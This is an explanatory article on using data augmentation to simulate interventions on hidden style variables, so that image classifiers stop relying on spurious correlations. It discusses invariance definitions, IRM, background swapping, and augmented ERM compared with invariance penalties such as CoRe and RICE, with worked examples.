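# Learning predictors that ignore hidden causes by simulating interventions with data augmentation

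## What does it mean to be invariant to a cause that nobody observes?

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples to predict a target, such as the name of an animal, from an input, such as a photograph. It can learn to use any feature that accompanies the target in those examples, even one unrelated to the right answer. Such an association is *spurious*, meaning that we should not expect it to hold in new data. One remedy is *data augmentation*, in which the modeller alters each training input in a way that should not change the right answer, such as by shifting a photograph's colours, and trains the model on the altered versions too. For years, practitioners relied on rules of thumb to do this. Since about 2020, researchers have also explained it in terms of causal inference, as a way to imitate an experiment on a cause that they can neither record nor control.

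The standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) about a classifier that separates cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". That network then misclassifies a cow photographed on a beach.

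The example is adapted from a real one, without camels, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Given a few photographs of cows, a commercial tagging service identified the cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed or mislabelled cows by the sea. The paper's measurements come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from those locations and 41.04% from nine new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the scenery behind the animal is probably only part of what differs between places.

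Current models have the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them less and less, and the accuracy of 35 vision models fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched pairs to the worst. A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier benchmark of animals in unusual settings, where most failures turned out to be confusions between similar classes. Bersch and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a second test, where they painted the object out of the picture and six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, from about a thousand possible classes. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such associations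 help explain why models that handle both images and text report objects that are not there.

### Causes, confounders and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) draw one that fits the cows and camels. The country where the photographer worked affects both the animal and the landscape in the photograph. In Switzerland, for example, a cow is more likely than a camel, and a pasture is more likely than a desert. The pixels depend on both the animal, which determines the shapes, and the landscape, which determines the colours. The country is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes animal and landscape correlated although neither causes the other.

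The *content*, C, is the part of the input that determines the right answer, here the animal's shape. The *style*, S, is the part that should not affect the prediction, here the landscape. Both are hidden because the dataset contains only pixels and labels.

Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of photographs, each showing a cow or a camel on grass or sand. In the first country, 90% of photographs show a cow and 90% have grass in the background, independently of each other. In the second, 90% show a camel and 90% have sand, again independently. When the photographs are pooled, the animal matches the landscape (cow with grass or camel with sand) in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Suppose also that the animals are so far away that their visible shape identifies them correctly only 75% of the time.

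Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Here that model predicts from the landscape whenever landscape and shape disagree. It scores 82% and is the right choice for these photographs. In a collection with the opposite association, it would score 18%, while a model that predicts from shape would still score 75%. A *distribution shift* is a change like this between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

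An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so cuts its dependence on its usual causes. It is written do(S=s) and differs from observing that S equals s. Among the pooled photographs with grass, 82% show a cow, so p(cow | S=grass) = 0.82. If somebody laid turf under every animal in both countries, only half of the animals would be cows, so p(cow | do(S=grass)) = 0.5. Ilse and colleagues stress that an intervention in this strict sense happens in the world before the photographer takes the picture, for example by moving a cow to a desert.

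Fixing the landscape at one value is a *hard* intervention. A *soft* intervention changes the mechanism that produces the variable without fixing its value, such as by adding random noise to the landscape's colours. Choosing turf or sand by coin toss would remove the association between animal and landscape entirely. Adding noise weakens the association, and weakens it more as the noise obscures more of the original colour.

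### Two senses of invariance

Researchers use "invariant" for two different properties, and a model can have one without the other.

The first kind of invariance concerns single inputs. Let T be a change that alters only style, such as swapping the grass behind a particular cow for sand. A classifier h is invariant in this sense if h(x) = h(T(x)) for every photograph x and every such T. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the causal version. Let X(s) be the photograph that would have resulted had the landscape been s and all else the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for every pair of landscapes s and s′. As Veitch and colleagues point out, nobody can check this condition from observed data alone, because the camera caught the cow in only one landscape at that moment.

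The second sense concerns populations. Here f(X) is a *representation*, a summary of the input on which a final classifier works. Take all the photographs that share one value of f(X) and ask how their labels Y are distributed. The representation is invariant if the answer is the same whichever value an intervention gives to the style:

p^do(S=s)(Y | f(X)) = p^do(S=s′)(Y | f(X)) for all s and s′.

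Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, build their method, ReLIC, on this condition.

The first property implies the second, as long as style does not cause the target. If changing the landscape alters neither f(X) nor Y for any animal, it cannot alter the distribution of one given the other. The converse does not hold, as the table shows with four representations from the invented case. The table also gives the accuracy of the best classifier that ERM could train on each representation.

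| Representation f(X) | Output unchanged when the landscape changes? | Same p(Y given f(X)) under do(grass) and do(sand)? | Accuracy on the pooled photographs | Accuracy after a coin toss sets the landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Shape only | Yes | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| Landscape only | No | Yes, vacuously | 82% | 50% |
| The whole photograph | No | Yes, vacuously | 82% | 50% |

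The constant representation, which assigns 0 to every photograph, has both properties but is useless for predicting whether a photograph shows a cow. Its output never changes, and the probability of a cow given f(X) = 0 stays at one half under any intervention.

Copying the whole input, f(X) = X, passes for a different reason. The condition requires agreement at the same value of f(X), but every photograph has grass in it under do(S=grass) and none does under do(S=sand). No value occurs in both populations, so there is nothing to compare. Arjovsky and colleagues also limit their definition to values that occur in every environment. Keeping only the landscape passes for the same reason, although the landscape is the feature one wants to exclude.

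The copy fails the test of the second kind of invariance once the original photographs are included as another population. Photographs with grass and a cow-like shape occur both in the originals and under do(S=grass), but cows make up 93% of them in the originals and 75% under do(S=grass). The test can therefore detect failures only where the populations it covers overlap.

Invariance alone does not keep a representation informative, so Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, define the goal as finding the counterfactually invariant representation that predicts the target with the least loss. In the table, only the constant and the shape meet this constraint, and the shape has the lower loss. Choosing the shape reduces accuracy on the pooled photographs by seven points, which is worthwhile only if the association with landscape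 is likely to change.

### Learning invariance from several environments

Both definitions refer to interventions that nobody has carried out, but existing data can sometimes stand in for them. An *environment* is a body of data from one set of conditions, such as one country or one hospital. If style varies between environments while the link from content to target stays the same, the differences between environments can partly substitute for an experiment. The practical reason to rely on these differences is that real interventions are often unethical or unfeasible, as Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*.

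*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. The procedure relies on the fact that the distribution of a target, given all of its direct causes, stays the same under hard or soft interventions on other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. For every subset of a list of candidate variables, it tests whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all environments. It then keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. The true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate of the test, and whenever it passes, every variable kept is a true cause.

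One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more under the interventions than without them, but the difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene. This makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first. The procedure is designed to be cautious, and it identifies no causes when there is only one environment, because the empty subset then passes.

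Photographs defeat this approach, because a pixel is not a plausible cause of anything and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns its own variables instead. It looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e,

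where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The sum penalises an uninformative Φ, and the constraint excludes features whose relation to the target drifts. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the best weight to put on greenness differs between the two, and that difference gives the landscape away.

In a linear example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the noise variance σ² of X₁ and Y changes between environments. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on X₂ gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20. ERM on the pooled data would still put a large weight on X₂, since X₂ predicts Y well in both environments.

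Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits, a task much like the invented case above. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, so no model that ignores colour could exceed 75% accuracy. Its colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM's was 70.8% and 66.9%. But IRM does not help on every problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments.

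The larger difficulty is getting the environments. Curators commonly shuffle their data, as the makers of the MNIST digits did when they mixed the writers of an older collection, and shuffling destroys the record of what varied from source to source. Splitting the data again at random does not recover that record, because every piece then follows the same distribution. IRM also needs the spurious association to vary among environments, so the text classification experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) use environments that the researchers built with associations of different strengths. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can suffice for reliable prediction under interventions, provided that every noise term in the system shifts between environments. Hidden variables add a further problem. Borriero and colleagues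 show that when an unobserved confounder affects both the target and its observed causes, only a weaker form of the invariance is guaranteed to hold.

Data augmentation relies on prior knowledge, so it doesn't require a second environment. Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances and augmentation as a way to enforce known ones. Someone who knows that the colour of the ground is irrelevant can perturb the colours in a single shuffled dataset to produce a substitute for the missing photograph X(s′).

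Because nobody observes the style, we can imitate only some interventions on it. To give every photograph the same grass, we would first have to identify the landscape in each one. We can add random noise without knowing the landscape, which is why Ilse and colleagues treat augmentation as a noise intervention and not as a fixed setting. The knowledge used to choose an augmentation can still be wrong. Mitrovic and colleagues note that nothing in the data distinguishes content from style, so the choice of augmentations implicitly decides which is which. Changing the colours is reasonable for cows and camels, but Wang and Veitch observe that a bird with different colours may be a different species.

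## When does changing the data count as intervening on the hidden cause?

For training, editing a photograph afterwards is as good as intervening on the landscape beforehand if both lead to the same pictures with the same labels. Ilse and colleagues work out when that is so from a model of how each picture comes about:

d := f_D(c), y := f_Y(c), h_d := f_Hd(d), h_y := f_Hy(y), x := f_X(h_d, h_y).

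The symbol := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. The equations describe the graph for cows and camels, where c is the confounder (the country), y is the animal, h_y is the content and x is the pixels. They also separate the landscape, which is the *domain* d, from the colours and textures it produces, which are the style h_d. A dataset may record x, y and d, but not c, h_d or h_y.

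### What each intervention cuts

Style and target (here, landscape and animal) are correlated because of the path h_d ← d ← c → y. This path runs from the style backward along the arrows to the confounder, then forward to the target. Statisticians call it a *backdoor path*, and it creates an association between style and target without carrying a causal effect from one to the other.

The intervention do(d), such as moving a cow to a desert, replaces the equation for d, which cuts the arrow from c to d. The landscape still determines the colours of the ground, but it is no longer correlated with the animal, so p(y | do(d)) = p(y).

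Augmentation is meant to imitate the intervention do(h_d), which cuts the next arrow, from d to h_d, as when somebody spreads sand over a pasture. Cows still live mostly in countries with pasture, so knowing where the photograph was taken would still help someone guess the animal. But a classifier that receives only the pixels cannot use the location, because d affects x only through h_d.

### When an edit matches an intervention

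Ilse and colleagues require that

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y).

Under *intervention-augmentation equivariance*, editing a photograph of an animal gives the same image as changing the ground and then photographing the same animal. Each random edit used must have a matching random intervention on the style, h_d. The edit leaves y and h_y unchanged, so the pair (aug(x), y) equals (f_X(do(h_d), h_y), y), which is a draw from p(x, y | do(h_d)), the distribution the real experiment would have produced.

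The condition is easiest to verify when the edits form a *group*, a set of reversible changes in which any two combine into another member of the set. Write g·x for the result of applying the change g to x. Suppose that f_X respects the group, so that changing the features and then taking the picture gives the same result as taking the picture and then changing it. Suppose also that g leaves the content as it was, so g·h_y = h_y. Then

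aug(x) = g·f_X(h_d, h_y) = f_X(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f_X(g·h_d, h_y),

and the last expression is an intervention that replaces h_d with g·h_d.

Rotating an aerial photograph by 40° gives the picture that the camera would have taken if it had been turned by 40°, apart from the missing corners. The camera's orientation is style, and a cow's outline is the same at any angle. But rotation can change the content of a handwritten digit, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Shifting the hue is also a rotation, around the colour wheel. Applied to a whole photograph, it recolours the cow along with the grass, so the condition g·h_y = h_y holds only if the coat's colour is not part of the content.

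Replacing the background is harder to justify, because a cow that really stood in a desert would have desert light on its flank and a shadow on the sand. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) acknowledge that their method does not make the pasted object consistent with its new surroundings. If a cow cut out of a pasture keeps a green tinge at its edges, some of the old style remains in the picture.

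In computer-rendered scenes, researchers can compare data augmentation directly with a real intervention, because they can change the style itself and render the scene again. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with seven kinds of object in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They trained one network to give similar outputs for pictures that differed by an ordinary colour distortion, and another for pictures rendered with different hues. A simple classifier could then identify the kind of object from the first network's outputs 42% of the time and from the second's 100% of the time, compared with about 14% by guessing. The distortion was clearly a poor substitute for rendering the scene with a different hue, though this does not prove that it altered the content, because a network trained in this way can discard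 content for other reasons.

The results for exact invariance in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) assume that the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data. Under this assumption, augmentation makes the estimate less variable. Mirroring animal photographs fits the assumption if as many animals face left as right. An augmentation meant to break a correlation has to violate it, because breaking the correlation changes the joint distribution of pictures and labels.

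### Why noise is easier to simulate than a fixed value

Suppose a pixel's brightness is the sum of style and content, x = h_d + h_y, and equals 7. Adding a random number ξ gives (h_d + ξ) + h_y, which is the brightness that a randomly lighter or darker ground would have produced, whatever h_d was. Setting the style to 0 would instead require subtracting h_d, and we can't tell from a brightness of 7 whether h_d is 2 or 3. Ilse and colleagues add that methods which estimate each picture's style and then set it to a common value seem to do worse than random perturbation.

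However, their notation for the noise intervention, do(h_d = ξ), describes a stronger intervention than the brightness example. It replaces the style with noise and cuts the arrow from d. They cite Peters and colleagues, whose noise interventions only rescale or shift the random part of a variable and leave the influence of its causes in place. The brightness example is also this weaker kind, called a soft intervention, because h_d + ξ still depends on h_d. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) interprets augmentation in a similar way.

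The range of the noise determines whether an augmentation achieves the stronger version. Say that grass has a hue of 120° and sand a hue of 40°. A random shift of up to 30° either way puts grass between 90° and 150° and sand between 10° and 70°, so the hue still always identifies the landscape. With shifts of up to 60°, the ranges overlap between 60° and 100°, and the hue identifies the landscape in two thirds of photographs. If the shift is equally likely to be any angle on the full circle, grass and sand both have a uniformly random hue, so hue no longer depends on the landscape. This shift randomizes only the hue, so a classifier can still use texture to tell grass from sand.

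### How much of the correlation is left

A variant of the cows and camels shows what partial randomisation does. A collection has equal numbers of both animals, and grass appears behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels, with sand behind the rest. Somebody picks a fraction q of the photographs at random and redraws their backgrounds by tossing a fair coin. Among the cows, a share 1 − q keeps the old rate of grass and a share q gets the coin's rate, so the new rates are

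cows: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q,  camels: 0.1(1 − q) + 0.5q.

The difference between them is 0.8(1 − q), which is zero only when q = 1. The table also shows the best possible prediction for an animal with a cow-like shape, assuming as before that shape indicates the correct animal 75% of the time, and that shape is independent of the landscape within each kind of animal.

| Fraction redrawn, q | Cows on grass | Camels on grass | Probability of a cow, given a cow-like shape on grass | Probability of a cow, given a cow-like shape on sand |
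|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 96% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 88% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 42% | 81% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The predictor labels a cow-like animal on sand a camel with no redrawing, but a cow at q = 0.5, because the landscape is then a weaker clue than the shape. Its labels therefore no longer depend on the landscape, although its confidence still does. The label switches at q = 0.375, where predicting from the landscape alone would be right 75% of the time.

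Practitioners often keep the original photographs and add augmented copies. With one fully randomised copy of each photograph, q = 0.5, and with four copies, q = 0.8.

Generating more pictures does not by itself raise q. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) use a similar causal graph with an unobserved confounder and note that a generative model trained on confounded pictures reproduces the confounding. They therefore steer the generator to apply the same changes of viewpoint and background to every category. They also prove that even a partial intervention can narrow the range of possible values for the causal effect of an image on its label. The range has width 1 − P(x | z), where z is the intervention. Any individual photograph x is extremely improbable, so its range remains close to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

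Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, comes closest to q = 1. They tested it on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear against water. A small network, trained on 287 images with roughly marked outlines, separates each bird from its background. Another network fills the hole the bird leaves, and the program pastes each bird onto a background it picks regardless of the bird's class.

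In the harder version of the test, the researchers removed every training image that broke the pattern, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. On each model's worst combination of bird and background, ERM's accuracy was 33.4% and AutoBackSwap's was 92.2%. Picking backgrounds from the whole collection, with no labels for land or water, still gave 91.7%. About three quarters of those backgrounds show land, so land and water backgrounds don't have to be equally likely, as long as their probabilities are the same for both classes of bird.

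Removing the whole correlation is not always right, though. The model of Ilse and colleagues treats everything the domain produces as irrelevant to the target. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) gives a counterexample from camera traps, where background details are specific to one camera but the habitat is a reliable clue to the species. Its augmentation therefore pastes an animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded that species. In terms of the example, q is 1 for the particular bushes in view and close to 0 for the habitat.

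In a real application, one usually cannot check that an edit changes all of the style and none of the content. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge this, although their procedure for selecting augmentations tests how well a classifier can still recognise the domain. They argue that an imperfect edit can help if the benefit of weakening the spurious association outweighs the harm from damaging the content.

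### Counterfactuals or draws from an experiment

An edited photograph can be either a *counterfactual*, the unobserved photograph of the same cow on sand, or one draw from the population of photographs that would exist if somebody had randomised the ground.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the counterfactual version. In the notation used here, their model is S := f_S(C, u), where u stands for everything else that shaped the style of this photograph. An augmentation replaces the mechanism f_S with one that also takes a random input, such as the size of a hue shift, and keeps C and u fixed. The model allows content to influence style, as when an animal's species affects where it stands, but not the reverse, because changing the style would then change the content too.

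Ilse and colleagues accept that each edited photograph is a counterfactual, but argue that making many random edits to many photographs averages out the individual cases and approximates the interventional distribution p(x, y | do(h_d)). Correct counterfactuals do have this distribution when averaged over the population, but a collection of edited photographs can also have it without containing any correct counterfactuals.

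For example, a generator might take a photograph of a cow on grass and return a different, randomly chosen cow on sand. Its outputs have the right mixture of animals, shapes and landscapes, so ERM could learn from them just as well as it could from a real experiment. But they are wrong as counterfactuals, because the cow changes along with the landscape. In the invented case, a quarter of cows have a camel-like shape, so 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the generator's pairs of input and output would match a cow-like shape with a camel-like one. Training that penalized differences within pairs would therefore penalize the model for using shape, which is the content.

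The counterfactual reading therefore assumes more, and, as with counterfactual invariance, nobody can test the extra assumption. An experiment that randomised the ground under a thousand animals could test only the interventional reading. Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*. In one experiment, they transform portraits of women, among whom blonde hair is over-represented, until hair colour matches its frequency in the whole dataset. They do not claim that an output shows how the same woman would have looked. Even for this more modest goal, their method needs a record of the nuisance attribute, here hair colour, for every training picture.

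The stronger assumption is fairly safe for a hue shift, because the animal's outline is still in the pixels. It is less safe for a generative model that redraws the picture. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes *image counterfactuals*, which are any edits that preserve the picture's identity, from *causal counterfactuals*, which require three steps. *Abduction* infers what is particular to the picture, *action* sets the chosen variable, and *prediction* recomputes everything that variable affects.

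In one causal model of chest X-rays, age influences whether fluid collects around the lungs, and both age and fluid reduce lung volume. Adding fluid to an X-ray should therefore shrink the lungs without changing the patient's age. When the age should have stayed the same, a generator that used only statistical associations was off by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 years for one that followed the causal arrows. The arrows have to be right for this to work. With the arrows reversed in a similar test on coloured digits, the causal generator did only as well as the worse of the two alternatives.

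Ibrahim and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect the fluid, using data in which they had made it correlate with the patient's sex. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Averaged over all settings, the AUC was 78.9% without augmentation, 81.7% with causally edited X-rays added and 82.3% with X-rays that the causal generator produced from scratch. Results with the generator based on associations were within 0.2 points of these in both cases. Edited X-rays tended to work better when most of the data had labels, and new ones when labels were scarce. The researchers attribute this to edited X-rays being more realistic and new ones more varied. These classifiers learned from labels alone, so they needed only a suitable distribution and could not make use of the pairing between edited X-rays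 and their originals.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does use that knowledge. Its method redraws the background of each Waterbirds image several times with a generative model, then trains a network to represent the versions of each bird alike before it learns the labels. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when the same pictures served only as extra labelled data. That comparison also removes a stage of training, so some of the 2.9-point difference may come from the additional training rather than from matching the versions.

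## Is training on augmented data enough, or must invariance be enforced?

There are two ways to train on edited photographs. A modeller can give each edited copy the label of its original and add it to the training set. Or the modeller can record which copy came from which original and penalise the model for treating them differently. Write h for the model, ℓ for the loss on one example, and T₁, …, T_K for the edits, one of which may leave the photograph unchanged. ERM on augmented data minimises

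(1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(h(Tₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Training with an invariance penalty minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (1/nK) Σᵢ Σₖ D(h(xᵢ), h(Tₖ(xᵢ))),

where D measures how far apart two outputs are and the weight λ sets how much that counts. The first loss compares every output with a label and never compares two outputs with each other. The penalty contains no labels, so it also works on unlabelled inputs, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, point out.

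### Why the augmented loss does not guarantee invariance

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) stress in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that augmented ERM minimizes the average loss over the transformations, which is a different goal from finding an invariant function. They prove that the two goals coincide for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, if the transformations form a group that acts linearly and the loss is averaged over the whole group. For example, if an augmentation flips the sign of one feature, the averaged loss is the same for a coefficient w on that feature as for −w. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so w must be zero there. Deep networks are not linear and their losses are not convex in the weights, so the proof does not cover them.

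Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of either handwritten digits or clothing, in all four quarter-turn rotations. Each network's outputs varied little across rotations of new images of the kind it was trained on. But as the digit network became more consistent across rotations of digits, it became less consistent across rotations of clothing, so it had not learned to ignore rotation in general. A penalty for inconsistent outputs might fail in the same way, since it too compares outputs only on training inputs, but the experiment did not include one. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging the model's outputs over all four rotations, which makes the result invariant to them on any input.

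Augmented ERM has a further weakness when the edits leave part of the spurious correlation in place. In the earlier collection, grass appears behind 90% of cows and 10% of camels, and shape identifies the animal 75% of the time. Suppose a modeller copies a random quarter of the photographs and tosses a coin to choose the landscape in each copy. The copies then make up only a fifth of the enlarged collection. The table shows the best predictions when ℓ and D are both squared differences and the penalty is averaged over the copied photographs.

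| Training | Probability of a cow, given a cow-like shape on grass | The same on sand | Accuracy on the original collection | Accuracy if the association reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, originals only | 96% | 25% | 90% | 10% |
| ERM, originals and copies | 93% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 81% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 76% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Penalty, λ → ∞ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

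With so few copies, ERM still labels an animal shaped like a cow as a camel when it stands on sand. The penalty works because it needs only some pairs in which the landscape changed, no matter how common grass and sand are in the whole collection. With one copy for every photograph, ERM would also classify by shape.

Even without a distribution shift, a penalty can make better use of the same data. Yang and colleagues prove this for linear regression with d features, N samples and noise of variance σ². Let d_aug be the number of dimensions that the augmentations perturb without affecting the target. A model that must make the same prediction for each original and its copies has an expected excess error of (d − d_aug)σ²/N. For ERM on the same augmented data, the error is (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentations. ERM's error can be larger because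 it may have to estimate coefficients for the perturbed dimensions from noisy labels, whereas requiring identical predictions removes those dimensions from the regression.

In their example, there are 30 features and 50 samples, σ = 1, and the augmentation perturbs 25 dimensions. Enforcing exact agreement gives an excess error of 0.1, while the formula allows up to 0.6 for ERM. This is consistent with Lyle and colleagues' result. If the augmentation only flips signs, the original and its copy cover the whole group, so d′ is zero and the two methods perform equally well. Doubling a feature does not complete a group, and ERM then does worse.

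The advantage is smaller in ordinary image classification. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, trained networks on 8 or 16 versions of each image, with and without a penalty on differences between the class probabilities predicted for those versions. The penalty raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On the larger ImageNet, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.1% with one network and from 81.3% to 81.9% with another. The ImageNet figures come from single training runs, and all the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

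Botev and colleagues also tried averaging a network's raw outputs over the versions of an image before computing the training loss, which is close to the remedy of Lyle and colleagues. Accuracy on single, unaveraged images fell to 69.6% on ImageNet with the first network. This loss only requires the average to fit the label, so a confident output on one version can make up for a wrong output on another. Averaging therefore makes the combined predictor invariant but not the network itself. Adding the penalty brought single-image accuracy back up to 80.4%.

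### Penalising variance within a group

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, propose a penalty that does not require anyone to know what the style is. Their method, *conditional variance regularisation* (CoRe), needs only a record that some images show the same object. A group Sⱼ contains images that share both a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. With m groups, the penalty is

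Ĉ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{i in Sⱼ} (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²,

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output before its conversion to a probability and μⱼ is the average output in group j. Training minimises the average loss plus λĈ. An image without a partner forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the penalty.

If the data contain no natural groups, the modeller can create them by augmentation, giving each augmented image the same identity as its original. CoRe penalises the variance of the outputs within each group. For a pair, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two outputs, so CoRe on augmented pairs is an invariance penalty in which D is a squared distance.

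Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a guarantee for logistic regression with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. In their model the image is k(C) + WS, where k can be any smooth function of the content C, but the q-dimensional style S acts linearly through a matrix W. Label and identity together determine the content, so images within a group differ only in style. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

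- Within every combination of label and identity, style varies continuously over a region around zero.
- W has full rank, so every change of style shows up in the image.
- As the sample grows, the number of images minus the number of groups is at least q with probability approaching one.

If the style can shift by an arbitrarily large amount, the worst-case loss of ERM is infinite with probability one. (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call ERM the *pooled estimator* because it ignores the groups.) Under the same shifts, the worst-case loss of CoRe with λ → ∞ converges to the lowest value that any weights can achieve.

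The proof uses the score xᵀθ, where θ is the vector of weights. Adding Δ to the style changes the score by ΔᵀWᵀθ. Unless Wᵀθ = 0, some direction of Δ moves the score towards the wrong class, and a large enough Δ in that direction makes the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y xᵀθ)) arbitrarily large. ERM has zero probability of reaching Wᵀθ = 0 exactly, because in any finite sample the random variation in style correlates at least slightly with the labels. CoRe uses the groups to reach Wᵀθ = 0. Two images in a group differ by W(S − S′), and an infinite penalty allows only weights that give both the same score. Once the groups supply q independent differences such as this, Wᵀθ must be zero.

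An image may have thousands of pixels and only a few dimensions of style, so a few pairs can be enough. But the contrast between an infinite and a finite loss exaggerates the practical difference. The worst-case loss is infinite whether a model relies on style very slightly or entirely, and CoRe with a finite λ would generally still rely on it very slightly. The linear effect of style is also a strong assumption. It roughly fits a change in brightness, which adds to every pixel, but not a person raising an arm.

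Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ran their experiments with neural networks and finite penalties. In the four below, a style feature is associated with the label in training, and they measured the error both with that association intact and after changing it.

| Task, with the misleading style feature | ERM error, same association | CoRe error, same association | ERM error, changed association | CoRe error, changed association |
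|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none (image quality) | 2% | 13% | 65% | 28% |
| Man or woman (glasses) | 2% | 6% | 39% | 24% |
| Adult or child, drawn as stick figures (movement) | 3% | 4% | 41% | 9% |
| Horse or elephant (colour) | 24% | 30% | 52% | 30% |

For the stick figures, 50 pairs among 20,000 images were enough. CoRe reduced the error in every task when the association changed, but raised it when the association stayed the same.

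A variant of the first task compares the two ways of using augmented copies. In the training set, photographs of people with glasses were more compressed and so had lower quality. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen copied 5,000 of the photographs with glasses at a slightly different compression and paired each copy with its original. ERM did no better with these copies than without them, because the copies also showed glasses at low quality and so preserved the association. CoRe's error under the reversed association fell to 13%, compared with 28% when it grouped photographs by person. The copies isolate quality as the feature to ignore, whereas photographs of the same person differ in many ways. ERM therefore needs an augmentation that weakens the correlation between style and label, while a penalty can succeed with one that only varies the style.

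### Penalising the largest change

*Regularized training with Invariance on Causal Essential set* (RICE) is the method of Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*. It starts from a set of transformations that leave the content unchanged and penalises only the one that changes the model's output most:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σᵢ max_T D(h(xᵢ), h(T(xᵢ))).

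Before training, the program generates every transformed version of every image. At each step it draws a small batch of originals and computes their ordinary loss. For each original, it then finds the transformed version whose output is furthest from the original's, and adjusts the weights to reduce both the loss and this distance. The update rule printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the distance penalty and would increase it. Labels are used only for the original images. Wang and colleagues derive the method from a proof that exact invariance to a suitable set of transformations minimises the worst-case loss.

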